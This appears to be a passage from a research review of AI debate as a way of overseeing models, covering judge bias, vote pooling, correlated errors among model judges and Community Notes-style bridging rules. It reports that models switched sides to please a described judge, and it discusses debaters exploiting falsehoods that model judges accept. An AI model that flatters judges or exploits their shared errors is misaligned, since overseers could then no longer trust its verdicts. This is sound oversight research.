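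None of the persuasion experiments above tests these calculations, because no participant heard fitted arguments for two opposing answers. The nearest test is Rahman and colleagues' experiment with model judges, whose accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the debaters knew the judge's persona. The two debaters' advantages from knowing the persona may have cancelled out, but the personas probably gave the judges little bias for either debater to exploit or overcome.

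### Debaters that choose the judge's side

A debater that can choose its answer can please the judge more easily by taking the judge's side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models do this. They used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They first recorded how four models answered. Then they told each model to persuade a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, and asked it to choose a side to defend.

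When the models were given a description of the judge, they often switched to the side that judge would favour, but without one they rarely departed from their original answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they expected no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Carro and colleagues call this switching sycophancy, although here the model defers to a judge rather than to a user.

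The experiment does not show that switching would have won more debates. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and never played the described person. The researchers also automatically assigned the other debater the opposite side, so the judge always heard both.

If debaters could choose which answer to defend, both might choose the one the judge already prefers, leaving it unchallenged. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start with the right answer, and debate between opposing sides corrects 35% of the mistaken judges and misleads 10% of the others. If the debaters are assigned opposing sides, 68 judges end up right. If both debaters know each judge's view and defend it, no judge changes their mind and only 60 are right. The other 40 never hear the case for the right answer. A debater who argued for it before one of those 40 would have a 35% chance of winning, compared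 with 50% if it agreed with its opponent.

If debaters knew only the overall split, they would do better here by defending the true answer, since well over 27% of judges start with it. Knowing each judge's view removes that incentive. So far, researchers have tested only whether models choose a described judge's side on moral questions. They have not tested whether both debaters would do this on factual questions, or how much it would reduce accuracy.

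Assigning the sides prevents the problem. Withholding the judge's profile may be less reliable. Salvi and colleagues point out that AI systems can infer personal characteristics from what people write, so a judge who asks questions may reveal a good deal.

Assigning sides forces some debaters to argue against their own view. Carro and colleagues found that all four models won more often when they argued for what they had originally answered, which the researchers take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' original views. In debates where both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, it chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each defended. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in its decisions.

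A separate comparison gave the opposite ranking. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It generally rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant, and these also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate argument, as lying often does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison with people holds. Alternatively, the less popular side of these dilemmas may have needed more explanation.

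Neither result comes from human judges, and without correct answers, we can't tell whether the winning side was right. Repeating the debates with a judge whose measured views differ from the debaters' would help test whether models argue better for what they believe. If the advantage disappeared or reversed, the original judge's agreement with the debaters' beliefs would be a better explanation for it.

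## Pooling the verdicts of judges who disagree beforehand

When a judge's own beliefs decide the verdict, one remedy is to have several judges vote. Whether this works depends on which way the judges lean and how similar their mistakes are.

Suppose 101 people vote after one of Carro and colleagues' debates. About half hold the true general belief and are right 70.2% of the time, and the rest hold the false one and are right 44.4% of the time. The average judge is right about 57% of the time, but if the judges make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This is because the opposing leanings largely cancel, and the judges' small average tendency to favor the truth decides the vote. If all 101 judges hold the false belief, the majority is right only about 13% of the time, compared with 44.4% for one of these judges alone.

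Independence between judges is a strong assumption, because they all read the same debate and one misleading speech could fool many of them. Judges who confer also influence each other, as the lay judges in Gothenburg did.

### Crowds from a single party

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested whether discussion among like-minded people makes a shared error worse. Participants exchanged answers to factual questions only with members of their own party, and their answers became more accurate. According to The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, each party's answers also moved closer to the other's, although the two parties never communicated.

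A group can improve in this way if its more accurate members revise their estimates less. Suppose the true figure is 50 and four people guess 52, 60, 70 and 78, an average of 65. If the first two move a tenth of the way towards that average and the last two move halfway, the new average is 63.2. The group moves closer to the truth even though everyone started too high. If the first two had moved halfway and the last two a tenth of the way, the average would have risen to 66.8.

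Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on the first guesses and on how centralised the group is, meaning how much a few members influence everyone else. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports Becker's caution that participants in the partisan experiment had a reason to be accurate. A group that wanted a particular answer might behave differently.

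These results may not carry over to verdicts, because a judge choosing between two answers can't move partway toward the others' view and may simply join the majority.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) compared ordinary people's ratings of news with those of professional fact-checkers. The crowd's performance had mostly levelled off by 26 people, and a small, politically balanced crowd could match the professionals on contested political news.

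### Votes and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues studied groups partly because Voudouris, Witte and Akata had suggested that juries might make a judge's errors harder to exploit. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to more confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it.

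Most of this gain came from the debate itself. The 216 individual members improved by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for the groups. Single judges were 58.6% accurate after these debates. If three such judges voted independently, their majority would be correct 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. Weighting votes by confidence may have helped a little more, but its 65.3% accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points.

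Shared beliefs still affected the verdicts after voting. With confidence weighting, groups in which most members held the true general belief improved from 72.2% to 86.1%, while groups in which most held the false one improved from 19.4% to 44.4%. Individual judges with the false belief had also reached 44.4%, so pooling gave no visible benefit when most of the group held that belief.

Some participants also discussed the debate after giving their own answers. Groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). In another version, each person exchanged short messages with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

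Both kinds of discussion raised people's confidence by about five points. If votes will be weighted by confidence, it is therefore probably better to collect them before the judges talk.

### Panels of models

Each model panel had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and each copy's instructions assigned it either a true or a false belief. The true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and the false belief had a majority of one in the other half. If every copy voted for its assigned belief, half of the panels would be right.

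The actual votes did little better. Majority voting among three judges rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and with seven judges it reached 56.3%. Neither the debate nor the larger panel made a statistically significant difference.

Requiring three-judge panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop was in panels where a majority of judges held the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

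Judges often gave in to the majority. When they discussed the debate without having to agree, 25% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When they had to agree, 54% of those in the minority and 5% of those in the majority changed theirs. Giving in didn't reliably move judges towards the right answer. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time, though this difference may be due to chance.

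Discussion helped when panels mixed judges from different models. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn from five models, while accuracy in panels of Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority judges in the mixed panels corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and gave up a right one 11.1% of the time.

But the judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models or the personas caused the difference. This matters in practice because a developer can quickly write many personas, whereas only a few companies make strong models. Carro and colleagues also did not test voting with mixed panels.

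### How similar model judges' mistakes are

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes by the same model. On a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones.

A standard formula for the number of independent votes equivalent to n correlated votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and about 1.3 when it is 0.7. On this benchmark, predictions that assumed independence differed from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that included the correlation. Panels that combined different model families also did worse than predicted under independence.

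In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether judges of different designs make the same mistakes. They compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. For 84 of the most confident errors by a decision model called Jev, they looked at how three language models from different companies had judged the same cases. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the match was 86.5%, compared with 48% expected. Pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

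These judges were marking essays and chatbot replies, not debates. The human raters disagreed among themselves about most of the 84 cases, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible. Even so, a debater that finds a falsehood one model judge accepts can probably persuade much of the panel with it.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing sides

Human judges disagree more, but one side may have far more judges than the other. Bridging aggregation is meant to stop the larger side from deciding every vote. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

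In its first version, the system published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large enough group could therefore push through a note that the other side rejected. In February 2022 the company switched to an algorithm described by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

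The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers entirely from past ratings. If a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their factors is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The system chooses notes by the note intercept, which is the approval that remains after the algorithm accounts for viewpoint and generosity.

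The fitting procedure penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high intercept only if raters at different points on the scale like it.

For example, suppose 80% of raters are on side L and 20% are on side R. Note X appeals to 90% of L and 10% of R, and note Y appeals to 70% of each side.

| | Side L | Side R | Plain average | Equal weight to each side |
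|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Note Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Note X scores higher on a plain average, while note Y scores higher when the two groups have equal weight. The equation gives the same result if we ignore differences in generosity and assign every L rater a factor of +1 and every R rater a factor of −1. X then has a base rating of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4, which gives 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R. Y has a base rating of 0.7 and a factor of 0, so both groups rate it 0.7. If L made up 95% of raters, X's plain average would be 0.86, enough to pass the old 84% rule.

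The real algorithm estimates each rater's position from incomplete ratings, because it has no list of who is on which side, and raters can be anywhere on the scale. It also does not guarantee to give the sides equal weight, because the midpoint of the scale depends on the data, and a large majority may pull the midpoint towards its own side.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the current system also has additional models for particular topics and groups, minimum numbers of favourable ratings, and a filter on raters' records. It also rejects any note whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction. Each model still uses a single scale of viewpoints.

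### Results on X

Wojcik and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm with survey experiments. People with different politics found the notes it selected helpful, and reading a note made people less likely to agree with the misleading claim. On the live platform, people who saw a note on a post were also less likely to reshare it.

The evidence that bridging selects better notes than the old rule is weaker. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten people to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters also became less neatly divided into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other things changed on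 the platform at the same time, so the new rule may not have caused this.

Bertani and colleagues cite estimates that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note display one, and that the note appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, about 95% of all reposts happen within 26 hours.

Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.3 million notes in data from June 2026 and found that X published 10.85% of them. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Disagreement between sides probably explains much of this gap, but not every unpublished note went unpublished because of disagreement. A third of all notes had fewer than 20 ratings, and some notes were presumably bad.

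The effect of disagreement is easier to see in notes that many people rated. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale of viewpoints, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note that both left and right find helpful can therefore still go unpublished because it divides people who trust health agencies from people who don't. Some of these notes may also have been less helpful. X published only 0.45% of the notes that divided raters politically but not on the second scale.

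Organised groups can also get a note removed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps updating its decisions as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after the disputed post's author asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against it. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) adds that a small number of very active raters can affect which notes keep their status.

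AI systems now write some of the notes that people rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares AI-written notes with human-written ones and with collaborative notes that go through several versions. It measures helpfulness by the note intercept and counts only notes that received a definite status, so it leaves out notes still waiting for enough agreement, where a difference in how well notes win over both sides might be easiest to see. A model trained to raise its notes' intercepts would learn to write what both sides accept, whether or not it is true.

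### Agreement is not truth

The main objection to bridging is that it can penalise an accurate note that one side dislikes. If 90% of L and 20% of R approve of such a note, it scores 0.55 when the sides are weighted equally. It then loses to any note that 70% of each side likes, including one that repeats a misconception both sides share. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that the system systematically does too little about polarising posts around elections.

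In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, one of the system's designers, says that people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. If they can't agree, he argues, the note might not have changed many minds anyway. He adds that a reasonable number of notes appear even on the most polarising subjects, often about objective details such as whether a video is two years old.

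The point about changing minds is convincing for a platform, which can leave a post without a note until someone writes a better one. It is much less convincing for a debate, where the verdict should be right even if half of the judges would never accept it. The point about accuracy is more relevant to debate. If opponents can agree on the age of a video, they may also agree on how to settle the small, checkable disputes that debaters are supposed to reach by repeatedly narrowing their disagreement. Bridging is probably safer for those disputes than for a broad question such as whether vaccines work.

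### A bridging rule for debates

Carro and colleagues' figures suggest that bridging would help once about 78% of the judges hold the false belief, the point at which a plain majority in a large crowd goes wrong. Giving equal weight to the group with the true belief and the group with the false one gives the truth an average of 57% after a debate, however many judges are in each group. A bridging rule would therefore protect the honest debater from a large but persuadable majority, and debaters would gain less by repeating what most judges already think.

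The same rule can also give a stubborn minority too much power. Suppose 95% of judges belong to a group that is right 85% of the time, and the other 5% belong to a group that is right 10% of the time. The correct answer gets 81% of a plain vote, but only 47.5% if each group has equal weight, so it loses. Equal weighting selects the correct answer only if the two groups' accuracies add up to more than 100%. If both groups share a false belief, bridging fails just as a majority vote does.

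Developers could withhold the reward when the groups disagree, much as X leaves a post without a note. Fewer false answers would then earn a reward, but the debaters would learn little from the most contested questions.

Experimenters would also need to know which judges usually disagree. Community Notes requires at least ten ratings from each rater before it counts them, but each human participant in Carro and colleagues' study judged only one debate. Asking judges about their beliefs beforehand would be quicker, but the experimenter would have to guess which beliefs matter, and a single left-right question would miss differences in trust. Model judges may have few real disagreements to bridge, since their errors are so similar.

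Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues tried a bridging rule, and it appears to be untested in AI debate. Reanalysing Carro and colleagues' votes would reveal little, because their judges were split almost evenly between true and false beliefs. A better test would use questions with known answers and recruit some groups in which most judges start with the wrong belief and others in which most start with the right one. Researchers could then count how often bridging and a plain vote choose the right answer in each kind of group.
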